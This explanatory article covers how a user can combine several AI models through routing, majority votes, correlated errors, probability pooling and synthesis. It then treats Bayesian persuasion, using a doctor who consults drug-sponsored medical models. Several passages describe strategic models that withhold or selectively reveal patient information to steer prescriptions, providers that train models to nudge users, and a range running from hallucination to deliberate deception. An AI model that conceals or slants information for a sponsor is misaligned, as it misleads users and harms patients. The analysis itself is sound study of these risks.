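# Committees of AI Models: How One User Can Combine Several Models, and What Happens When Each Pursues Its Own Ends

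## What is a committee of AI models, and what makes its members strategic?

A committee of AI models is a set of two or more models that one user consults about the same decision. The user has to choose an action, and the best action depends on a fact about the world that she does not know, called the state. The models hold information about the state, since their training covered far more material than she could read, but she trusts no single model completely. So she asks several and combines their answers. Each model, together with whoever sets its objective, is a member of the committee. A member's provider is the company or developer that trains and deploys its model.

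Committees of this kind already exist as products. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), Microsoft added a feature called Council to Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot software, on March 30, 2026. Microsoft says Council sends one question to agents built on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keeps each report in full, and adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they differ, and what is unique to each. The user then picks a report or merges them.

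How much she gains from this depends on why the reports differ. One of the models may have made a mistake, or somebody may profit from what she does. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second possibility with a doctor who consults medical models that drug companies have built or sponsored. A numerical version of this example introduces the basic terms.

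### The doctor's problem

A doctor must prescribe one of three drugs. Her patients are of three equally common types, A, B and C, which she cannot tell apart by examination. The drug is denoted *a*, the patient's type *y*, and the patient's benefit *q(a,y)*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are invented.

| Patient type | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
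| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A utility function assigns each pair of action and state a number that measures how good that outcome is for a given party. The doctor cares only about her patient, so her utility function is *q*. Giving drug 1 to a patient of type A is worth 0.7 to her, and giving drug 3 is worth 0.5.

Since she does not know the patient's type, she compares the drugs by expected utility, which is the average of an action's utilities over the possible states, each weighted by its probability. This is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.53, for drug 1, 0.43 for drug 2 and 0.47 for drug 3, so without advice she should give everybody drug 1. If she knew each patient's type, she would give drug 1 to type A, drug 2 to type B and drug 3 to type C, and would get 0.7 every time. This 0.7 is her first-best utility, the utility she would get if she knew everything that she and the members know.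 Advice can therefore add at most about 0.17 to what she achieves alone.

Suppose she consults one model, which names the correct type for 80 per cent of patients and each of the wrong types for 10 per cent. Of 300 patients, 100 of each type, the model will label 100 as type C, of whom 80 are type C, 10 are type A and 10 are type B. If it labels a patient type C, her posterior belief (the probabilities she assigns to the states after receiving the message) is 0.8 for type C and 0.1 for each of the others.

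A best response is the choice that gives a party the highest expected utility, given what it believes and what everyone else is doing. With the posterior just described, drug 3 has an expected utility of 0.63, drug 1 of 0.58 and drug 2 of 0.20, so the doctor's best response is to switch to drug 3. If the model were right only half of the time and split its errors evenly, drug 1 would have the higher expected utility after the same label, 0.55 against 0.525 for drug 3, and she would not switch.

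### Mistakes, other aims and strategy

So far we have treated the model as an instrument with a known error rate. Suppose a patient of type C, for whom drug 3 is best, comes in and the model recommends drug 1. This could happen for more than one reason.

The model may have misread the test results and mistaken the patient for type A, an error that benefits nobody. If a committee's members fail only in this way, the user's task is to combine their answers so that the mistakes do as little damage as possible.

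Or the model may have read and reported the results correctly, including the benefits, but still recommended drug 1 because its objective gives weight to something else, such as price. Its aims then differ from the doctor's, but its report is honest. The doctor loses nothing as long as she asked for the facts as well as the recommendation, because she can apply her own utility function to the facts and ignore the recommendation. A member is cooperative if it reports what it believes, even if that belief is mistaken or its aims differ from the user's.

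In the remaining case, the model labels the patient type A, or leaves out the test result that points to type C, because the doctor will then prescribe drug 1, which the model's sponsor sells. This member is strategic, meaning its behaviour maximises its own or its provider's utility, given how the user and the other members behave. It need not state anything false, because leaving out information or answering vaguely when a precise answer was available may be enough.

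A strategic member, unlike a faulty one, changes its answers according to how the user uses them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies an adviser who knows that the client may also consult an AI system, and finds that the more likely this second consultation is, the stronger the adviser's incentive to offset its influence. Suppose the adviser wants the client to settle on an estimate of 10, and expects her to average his figure with a predictable 6 from the AI. He will tell her 14. Averaging, a sensible remedy for independent errors, causes the distortion here. An error rate measured when the client consulted the adviser alone would not help her judge what he tells her now.

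Much work on using several AI systems together assumes that this problem does not arise. Collina and colleagues mention Constitutional AI, a training method in which one AI system criticises and revises another's outputs, and which relies on the critic being aligned enough to give useful feedback. They also mention agreement protocols, in which two parties exchange beliefs until their beliefs converge, and which assume that each party states its true belief in every round.

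A user often cannot tell from one bad answer what kind of member gave it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) presents a taxonomy that runs from hallucination, where a model produces a falsehood without pursuing any goal, to strategic deception. Strategic deception requires goal-directed behaviour, some understanding by the model of its own situation, and the ability to represent what others believe. The paper argues that documented cases establish these capabilities in current models, but it leaves open how common strategic deception will become as capabilities grow. For the doctor, a run of errors that all favour one company would be stronger evidence of strategic deception than a single error, but it would not be conclusive, because skewed training data could produce the same pattern.

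### Whose aims a strategic member serves

The provider is the obvious candidate for the strategic actor. Collina and colleagues mostly write as if the designers were the ones acting strategically, and they cite existing concern that developers train models to move users towards the developers' own politics. A provider that tests several versions of a model and keeps whichever sells the most of its product will end up deploying behaviour that serves its ends, whether or not anything inside the model represents those ends.

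Providers may not fully act this way today. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) also treat providers as the players in a game, but they acknowledge that developers today arguably tune their models, in general, to be useful to the individual user. They model a future in which providers care about whole populations of clients, and about things like resource use and market position.

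The strategic party could also be the model itself, if training has given it unintended aims. Collina and colleagues allow for this too, and suggest viewing training as a random process that targets the user's utility function but often lands far from it, so that each model is accidentally misaligned in its own way.

It is less clear that present models have utility functions in a sense that would make them players. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes the claim by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) that language models have coherent preferences when forced to choose between statements, and that this coherence grows with scale. It varied the choices systematically and found no such growth within one family of models, where GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did reproduce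 the consistent choices, but found that models offered highly preferred outcomes as a reward for good work did no better than when they were offered dispreferred outcomes or nothing. This held for every task and every model they tested.

These results are evidence against treating a current model as an agent that pursues stable goals of its own across contexts. They do little to undermine treating the provider as the strategic party, because a provider shapes a model's behaviour by training it and does not need to offer it rewards in conversation. For now, it is safer to read a member's utility function as a description of what its provider selects for.

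### Fixed rules and equilibrium

A strategic member chooses a conversation rule, which is a fixed policy for answering any message given what the member knows and what has been said so far. For a deployed model, the rule amounts to its weights plus any safety layer and refusal policy the provider has added. The user also has a rule. For instance, she may ask every member the same question, or take the most promising answer and ask the other members to criticise it.

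Commitment is the assumption that each member's rule is fixed and known before the user decides how to use it. The doctor's 80 per cent belief depended on this assumption. Suppose the provider secretly replaced the model with one that labels every patient type C. The probability that a patient with that label is type C would then be one third, but the doctor would still believe it was 80 per cent. She would give everyone drug 3 and get 0.47 on average, less than the 0.53 she got with no advice.

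Under commitment, all providers first fix their rules at the same time. The user observes the rules and decides how she will question the members and act on their answers. Then the patient arrives, the conversations take place, and she prescribes. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) defend the commitment assumption by arguing that training a new model takes substantial time and money, so users can try out the deployed models and learn how helpful each one is. The user learns about a rule by using the product and seeing its past answers to her and to others, so she does not have to inspect any weights.

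This is a reasonable picture of a model with static weights, but Collina and colleagues accept that it will fit less well as AI agents begin to keep memory between sessions. It also makes the strong assumption that the user draws correct inferences from everything she hears.

Once the user's best response is settled, each provider's result depends on its own rule and its rivals' rules. An equilibrium is a set of conversation rules in which no member can gain by changing only its own. The idea also applies outside committees, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard example. In the version Shaki and colleagues use, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does (0 rather than −2, or −4 rather than −5), so mutual defection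 is the only equilibrium, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone in it, and whether a committee's equilibria are good for the user has to be proved.

### Three sponsors

The doctor's problem becomes a game once each drug's manufacturer has a model in the committee. This setting is fairly realistic. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News figure that about 65 per cent of US doctors use OpenEvidence, a chatbot funded partly by pharmaceutical advertising. The advertising does not by itself show that the chatbot's answers favour the advertisers. Drug makers had influenced doctors' software before such chatbots existed. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 press release *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes a software firm that admitted taking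 an opioid maker's money to influence prescriptions.

Let the maker of drug 1 sponsor member 1, and likewise for drugs 2 and 3. Each sponsor values the patient's benefit and also gains a bonus *b* when the doctor prescribes its own drug. The utility function of member *i* is therefore

*Uᵢ(a,y) = q(a,y) + b* if *a* is drug *i*, and *Uᵢ(a,y) = q(a,y)* otherwise,

with *b* = 0.3. No entry in the table of benefits exceeds 0.7, so all utilities stay between 0 and 1.

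When a patient of type A receives drug 1, member 1 has a utility of 1.0 and members 2 and 3 have 0.7 each. A weighted average multiplies each number by a non-negative weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to one. With weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter, the average of these utilities is 0.5 + 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.85. Whole utility functions can be averaged the same way, entry by entry. Collina and colleagues find that rivalry helps the user under a condition that concerns averages of this kind.

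Because of the bonus, a sponsor does better with its own drug whenever the patient would lose less than 0.3 by taking it instead of the best one. For each type of patient, the drug that gives each party its highest utility is as follows.

| Patient type | Doctor | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drug 1 | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
| B | Drug 2 | Drug 2 | Drug 2 | Drug 2 |
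| C | Drug 3 | Drug 1 | Drug 3 | Drug 3 |

All three models can read a patient's type from the record without error, so nothing that goes wrong here is due to a mistake. The doctor cannot read the type, but she knows the table of benefits, the size of the bonus and which company is behind each model.

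## How can one user combine several models, if they are cooperative?

In this section, we set aside the sponsors' bonus and assume that the doctor's models are all cooperative but sometimes misread the patient's record. The methods for combining their reports differ in what she must know about the models, what access to them she needs, and how many model calls she must make.

### Routing

Routing sends each question to one member and uses only its answer. A router is a rule or a small model that predicts from the question which member will do best. To build one, the doctor needs past cases with known outcomes. She might learn from them that one model is better with blood tests and another with scans. After that, each question takes only one model call plus a small amount of computation for the router. But she never sees a second answer, so she loses the warning that disagreement would have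 given her. Providers may also adapt their models so that routers send them more questions.

Even a perfect router would fail when every member is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of models that grade work against a rubric, measured how often all the judges in a matched set got the same pair of items wrong. On most of the graded datasets, the share was between 17.2 and 31.5 per cent. On one, ELLIPSE, it was 64.0 per cent, so a perfect router would have been right on only 36.0 per cent of the pairs.

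### Majority vote

In a majority vote, the doctor puts the same question to every member and takes the answer that more than half give. She needs no past cases and no access to the models beyond the text of their answers. The answers must be comparable, such as a yes or a no, and five members require five calls. Software engineers had a similar idea, N-version programming, before language models existed. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes it as running independently written modules in parallel and combining their outputs, so that the system tolerates a fault in one of them.

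The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Suppose five models each answer whether the patient is of type C, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is the number of ways to choose *k* models out of five, times 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ. The majority is right if *k* is three, four or five:

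10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

So five models that are right 70 per cent of the time give a committee that is right 83.7 per cent of the time. Now suppose that with probability 0.6 all five repeat a single draw, perhaps because they learned from the same misleading textbook, and otherwise they err independently as before. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right with probability

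0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755.

Most of the gain is lost, and adding members will not restore it. As the committee grows, the second term rises towards 0.4, so accuracy approaches 82 per cent but cannot exceed it. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *SoK*, a survey of infrastructure for AI agents that trade with one another. If each member errs with probability *e*, below one half, and the errors of any two members have correlation *ρ*, there are committees of every size whose majority errs with probability at least *ρe*. Here *ρ* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.3, so the majority errs at least 18 per cent of the time, which matches the 82 per cent limit on accuracy.

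The effective number of votes expresses the loss in another way. For *n* members it is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

the number of independent voters whose average error would vary as much as the committee's does. The five correlated models are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 votes.

The doctor must also choose a voting rule when there are more than two answers. Suppose three of seven models rank drug 1 first, drug 2 second and drug 3 last, two rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 2, 1. Plurality counts only first places, so it selects drug 1 with three votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so it selects drug 2 with nine points against six for each of the others. Drug 2 is also the Condorcet winner, because it would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* treats the choice of rule as a value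 judgement, since different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings.

### How alike do models err?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 per cent, against a chance rate of 13 per cent. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

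Choosing models from different providers helps less than one might hope. On Helm, sharing a provider raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 5 points higher. Provider and architecture mattered more on the Hugging Face data, but more accurate models also made more similar errors there. So a user who picks the strongest model from each of several companies is picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

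The jury calculation needs to know how often two models fail on the same question, which their rate of agreement on the wrong option does not reveal. Kohli (2026) measured these shared failures directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items in each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they picked the likelier of two explanations. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

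| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall against independent voting (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

On MNLI the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes for nine models and no more than about 2.6 for a committee of any size. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so unanimity is useful evidence but not near-certainty.

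Part of the shortfall could reflect hard questions more than defects the models share, since a third of the items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most. Kohli controlled for difficulty by simulating independent votes separately for easy, medium and hard items, and found that it explained only 6.8 per cent of the MNLI shortfall. With ten difficulty levels instead of three, at least two thirds of the shortfall was still unexplained on every dataset. Some "errors" may still have been defensible readings that a narrow human majority rejected.

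That panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since replaced several of its members. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found a similar result with a much larger committee of 32 judges on the same kind of data. Matched on error, the committee's effective size on the MNLI items was about 2.3, and it had already reached 96 per cent of the limit for that pool of models.

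Comparing a committee with its best single model is a hard test, because the best model is known only in hindsight. Kohli's best model was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and a user without labelled cases would not have known which to choose. The members were right on about 67.5 per cent of the MNLI items on average, so the vote beat picking a model at random by about 4.5 points on average.

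Voting also works well against faults specific to one member, such as a model's tendency to favour its own answers when grading. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a majority vote across five model families significantly reduced this bias for four of the five members on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, the reduction was not significant for any individual member. Some of the bias survived because the judges wrongly marked the same failed requirements as met, and a vote cannot remove an error that most of the voters make.

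### Committee size and the threshold for approval

Suppose the doctor wants a committee of models to approve or reject a draft treatment plan. She must decide how many models to ask and how many must say yes. Sun and colleagues tested both choices on 120 requests with existing answers, 24 at each of five levels of human-rated helpfulness. They counted the 48 answers in the top two levels as acceptable and the other 72 as poor. Eight small models running on local machines scored every answer, and the researchers formed all 156 possible committees of one, two, three, five and seven members. They tested each committee with strict majority and unanimous voting, and with two ways of reading the models' output, one of which recovered scores in a slightly wrong format, for a total of 624 configurations.

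Under majority voting with the rescued scores, single models approved between 19 and 67 of the 72 poor answers, while committees of seven approved between 42 and 50. The median number approved stayed between 44 and 45 at every odd committee size. With a larger committee, the user therefore avoided results as bad as the worst single model's but also gave up results as good as the best one's, and the typical result did not improve.

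Correlation may not be the whole explanation. Five of the eight models individually approved more than half of the poor answers, and the jury theorem implies that when independent voters are usually wrong, their majority is wrong even more often. Seven independent judges who each approved 60 per cent of the poor answers would approve 71 per cent of them by majority. Sun and colleagues note that separating the effect of correlation from that of individual error would require comparing the models' votes with independent votes that have the same approval rates.

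The voting threshold had a larger effect than the number of models. A pair of models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, approved 17 poor answers when both had to agree. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, lowered that to 13 under unanimity and raised it to 34 under majority rule. But under unanimity the committee also withheld approval from more of the acceptable answers and more often reached no decision because a vote was missing. Unanimity suits a doctor for whom approving a harmful plan is much worse than delaying a good one. In the original pair, Gemma's vote added very little. Qwen alone had approved 19 poor answers, and Gemma approved 17 of them and gave no usable vote on the other two.

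### Averaging scores and beliefs

A vote discards how sure each model is. The doctor can keep that information by asking every model for the probability of each patient type, averaging the probabilities, and applying her own table of benefits. Suppose two models each give a patient probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for types A, B and C, and a third is certain of type C. Drug 1 has a slightly higher expected benefit than drug 3 under the first two models' probabilities (0.60 against 0.59), so it wins a vote on drugs by two to one. But drug 3 has the higher expected benefit under the averaged probabilities of 0.20, 0.07 and 0.73 (0.63 against 0.60).

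She was right to switch if the third model had detected something the others missed. If it was merely overconfident, the average let one bad report determine the result. The median of three scores guards against this because it ignores how extreme the outlier is. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges for this reason and uses the mean only when it excludes one judge for sharing a vendor with the model under test. If two judges mark a requirement as met and the third does not, the mean is 0.67, a score none of them gave, while the median is 1.

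The average can also give better members more weight. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a member that is right with probability *p* is proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a model that is right 90 per cent of the time should count about 2.6 times as much as one that is right 70 per cent. Estimating the weights requires labelled cases, as routing does, and the formula assumes independence, which real models lack. Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall.

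### Multiplying output distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response before one is drawn, and the user can combine these probabilities directly. Multiplying them has a useful property when the members descend from a common ancestor. Suppose several developers start from the same reference model, which gives response *y* the probability *p₀(y)*. Developer *i* then trains a new distribution *p* to earn a high average reward *rᵢ*, with a penalty for moving away from the reference:

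maximise E[*rᵢ(y)*] − *β* KL(*p* ‖ *p₀*).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* has moved from *p₀*, and *β* sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, takes as a building block:

*pᵢ(y)* = *p₀(y)* exp(*rᵢ(y)*/*β*) / *Zᵢ*,

where *Zᵢ* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Now give each member a non-negative weight *wᵢ*, with the weights summing to one, raise each distribution to the power of its weight, and multiply. The powers of *p₀* combine into *p₀* itself, and the exponents add:

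∏ *pᵢ(y)*^*wᵢ* ∝ *p₀(y)* exp( Σ *wᵢrᵢ(y)* / *β* ).

This is the exact solution again, with Σ *wᵢrᵢ* in place of *rᵢ*. So the weighted geometric mean of the models, rescaled to sum to one, is the model that training on the weighted sum of their rewards would have produced, with the same reference and *β*. The user gets it without training anything. Statisticians call this way of combining distributions logarithmic pooling. If the developers used different values of *β*, member *i*'s reward enters with weight *wᵢ*/*βᵢ*, so the reward of a model whose developer let it move further from the reference gets more weight.

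The sponsored models show what this can do for the doctor. Suppose again that there is a bonus of 0.3, and that each sponsor trained its model on its own utility function, with *β* = 0.1 and a reference that gives the three drugs equal probability. The models answer as trained, however she uses the answers. For a patient of type A, member 1 gives drug 1 a probability of 0.99, while members 2 and 3 each give their own drug 0.71 and drug 1 only 0.26. If each votes for its favourite, the result is a three-way tie. The equally weighted pool gives drug 1 a probability of 0.79. Each drug receives one third of a bonus in the averaged reward, so the bonuses cancel and the drugs are ranked by patient benefit. The cancellation depends on which models are in the pool. Without member 3, drug 3 would receive no bonus, and for a patient of type C the averaged reward would be 0.75 for drug 1 and 0.70 for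 drug 3, even though drug 3 is better for that patient.

Pooling also counts how strongly a model prefers a response, which a vote does not. In one of Vojnović's examples, one agent gives a first response a reward of 6, and two others give a second response a reward of 1. The single agent has only a quarter of the total weight, but its response wins by 1.5 to 0.75. Counting strength of preference is useful but also risky, because developers have no common scale for rewards and the model with the largest numbers can dominate. A product is also sensitive to zeros. If the doctor in the previous example had multiplied her three models' reports, the model that was certain of type C would have ruled out types A and B for the whole committee.

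The method requires more access than any other, because the user needs each member's probabilities for all the candidate responses, which providers that return only text do not supply. The calculation is trivial for three drugs but infeasible for all possible paragraphs. In practice, the user therefore multiplies the members' probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which only approximates the pool of whole responses.

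### Synthesis, and mixing against repetition

Open-ended answers rarely match closely enough to tally, so the user can instead have a model write a new answer from them. In a mixture of agents, several models answer the question, and an aggregator model reads the question and all their answers and writes a final one. The output may go through more rounds of the same process. This works with any models that return text. With five models answering and one aggregating, a single round takes six calls, and the aggregator has a long prompt to read. Microsoft's Council leaves any merging to the user.

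The aggregator brings its own errors. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judges another against its own answers, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An aggregator that relies on its own knowledge to choose among the proposals would have the same weakness. (Having the members argue with one another is a further option, with problems of its own.)

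The answers being combined can all come from one model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) introduced Self-MoA, which samples one strong model repeatedly and has an aggregator synthesise the results. A comparison with the usual mixture of models showed a trade-off between the diversity and quality of the proposals, and seeking diversity alone could make the final answer worse.

This can happen even when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 86.8 per cent of the time, which is 3.2 points worse than the best model alone. Sampling one model repeatedly avoids this dilution and averages out the randomness in its answers, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time.

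The 2026 results also favour the single model, though they compare committees with one answer from the best member rather than with repeated samples from it. These results include Kohli's figures and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which found that the median of several judges was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge in any of four conditions. In one comparison, the best single judge was Decider, a specialised decision model. It made 84 confident errors, and on 73 of them the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer.

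*Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (2026) matches scientific papers with reviewers, and its full committee did better than smaller ones. The evaluators had different jobs: a "theorist" looked for mismatches in the mathematics, and an "application" expert checked the field. Such a committee gains by covering more of the problem, which does not require outvoting mistakes.

### What copies of one model can add

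Giving members different jobs can be useful even when they are all copies of the same model. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when combining copies gives a user an output that no single query could have produced. They use a principal-agent model, in which one party sets the rewards for another but cannot dictate what it does. They represent an output as a list of non-negative amounts of various characteristics, some wanted and some not. Each copy maximises the reward its prompt expresses, within a limit on the total amount of these characteristics. The user faces two obstacles. The copies may be unable to produce some combinations of characteristics, and her prompts can reward only coarse features, each of which mixes several characteristics.

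In the examples, the output has three amounts (*x₁*, *x₂*, *x₃*), and the prompt can reward two features, *x₁* + *qx₃* and *x₂* + *qx₃*. Combining copies can then help through three mechanisms.

**Feasibility expansion** combines outputs to get one that the model cannot produce on its own. Suppose a user wants *x₃* without the by-products *x₁* and *x₂*, but the model can never produce more *x₃* than *x₁* and *x₂* combined. One prompt yields (1, 0, 1) and another yields (0, 1, 1). If the user keeps only what the two outputs share, by taking the smaller amount in each position, the result is (0, 0, 1), which has no by-products.

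**Support expansion** combines characteristics that one prompt cannot elicit together. Suppose the user wants equal parts of *x₁* and *x₂*, with *q* = 0.6 and no limits on what the model can make. If she prompts one copy to increase both features, it produces only *x₃*, because one unit of *x₃* adds 0.6 to each feature, while half a unit each of *x₁* and *x₂* adds only 0.5. If she instead asks one copy for the first feature alone and another for the second, and averages their outputs, she gets (½, ½, 0).

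**Binding-set contraction** is less intuitive. The model can make pure *x₃*, but with *q* = 0.2 no reward elicits it, because the by-products raise the features faster than *x₃* does. However, the model can never produce more by-product than *x₃*. Prompting a copy for each feature pushes the outputs to that limit, at (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their common part is again (0, 0, 1), where the limit does not bind.

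Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining copies of a model extends the user's reach only if it uses at least one of these three mechanisms, however crude or skilful her prompts are. Feasibility expansion is always enough. The other two are not, but the paper gives stronger versions of them that make the condition both necessary and sufficient. It follows that if the model has no limits on what it can produce, keeping only what several answers share never gives the user anything that a single query could not. Adding answers together can still help her in that case, as it does in the support example, where the obstacle is the prompt.

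These results describe which outputs a user can reach if she knows which output she wants and each copy does what its prompt rewards. They therefore do not show whether five copies will name the right patient type.

The researchers also tested the mechanisms on real models by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers. In the test of support expansion, the goal was a mix of complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompts could mention only computer science theory and economics. The union of two lists was 43 per cent complexity theory and 47 per cent macroeconomics. The closest any single permitted prompt came was 74 per cent complexity theory and no macroeconomics. The two tests that kept only the papers common to the lists showed smaller gains. The results held in almost all variations with GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and mixtures of models. But when the researchers let one prompt name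 the narrow topics, that prompt alone produced an even split, so a user who can say exactly what she wants may not need a second copy of the model.

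## How can a model with its own aims mislead a user who reasons well?

Suppose the doctor consults a single strategic model. She knows its provider's aims and its conversation rule, and she draws the correct inference from every answer. The provider can still steer her, without any lies, by choosing in advance which information its model will reveal, a practice economists call persuasion.

### The prosecutor and the judge

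The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. She gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict only if her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

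The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome, so he cannot invent or suppress a result. The judge acquits everybody if the investigation reveals nothing, and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if it reveals the truth every time.

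He can do better with an investigation that is only partly informative. Let it have two possible outcomes, one pointing to guilt and the other to innocence. He wants the first as often as possible, so it should always occur when the defendant is guilty. Let *x* be the probability that it also occurs when the defendant is innocent. By Bayes's rule, the judge's posterior after this outcome is

P(guilty | outcome points to guilt) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

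This is at least 0.5 when 0.7*x* is at most 0.3, so the highest *x* he can choose is 3/7. The outcome then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

No other investigation gets him more convictions. The judge's posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3, and she convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.5. If she convicts with probability *c*, then 0.5*c* cannot exceed 0.3, so *c* cannot exceed 0.6.

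Of every 100 defendants, she convicts 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and acquits the other 40, who are innocent, so 70 of her verdicts are just. She would also have reached 70 by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. The advice doesn't help her because she acquits when the outcome points to innocence, as she would have anyway, and when it points to guilt the odds are exactly even, so convicting is no better than acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie. If she required slightly better odds to convict, the prosecutor would lower *x* slightly, and she would gain a little.

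### From the courtroom to a deployed model

The judge corresponds to the user, the verdict to her action, and whether the defendant is guilty to the state of the world. The prosecutor corresponds to the provider, his investigation to the model's conversation rule, and the outcome of the investigation to the answer the user reads. The legal duty to report corresponds to commitment.

The prosecutor can choose not to learn the truth, while a model may already have read the whole record. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this difference does not matter if the sender can commit to a disclosure rule. One of their examples is a school that knows its students' exact marks but issues only coarse grades.

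The doctor's table of benefits contains a similar case. Suppose her only adviser is the model sponsored by the maker of drug 3, and that this company cares only about sales. Without advice she gives everybody drug 1, so the company sells nothing. If the model named each patient's type, she would give drug 3 only to type C, a third of her patients. The best rule for sales is to reveal only whether the patient is type A. Truthfully telling her that a patient is not type A leaves types B and C equally likely, so drugs 1 and 3 both have an expected benefit of 0.45, against 0.40 for drug 2. If the doctor settles the tie in favour of drug 3, the company sells to two thirds of her patients. Their average benefit across all three types is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.53, the same as with no adviser.

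The sponsors described earlier were less extreme because they also valued the patient's benefit. If each sponsor were the doctor's only adviser, its best rule would give these results.

| Only adviser | What its model reveals | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.53 |
| Member 1 | Whether the patient is type B | 0.67 |
| Member 2 | Whether the patient is type C | 0.63 |
| Member 3 | Type B always, type A half of the time | 0.67 |
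| A fully aligned model | The type | 0.70 |

Members 1 and 2 get every prescription they want. Member 3 wants drug 3 prescribed to all patients of types A and C, but if its model gave both types the same label, the doctor would prescribe drug 1. The model therefore identifies half of the type A patients correctly and gives the other half the same label as type C. This is just enough to make drug 3 as good as drug 1, on average, for patients with that label.

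In this example the doctor does better when the sponsor shares some of her aims, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing two parties' preferences closer can also reduce the information that passes between them. Adding a second lawyer with the opposite aim can change the result too.

Under commitment, a user who knows the sender's rule can never do worse than she would with no advice, because she can ignore what she hears, though she misses the information the sender withholds. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much from persuasion under commitment as in any other form of communication with the same user, including cheap talk, where he can say anything and has promised nothing.

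### Bounds for a single adviser

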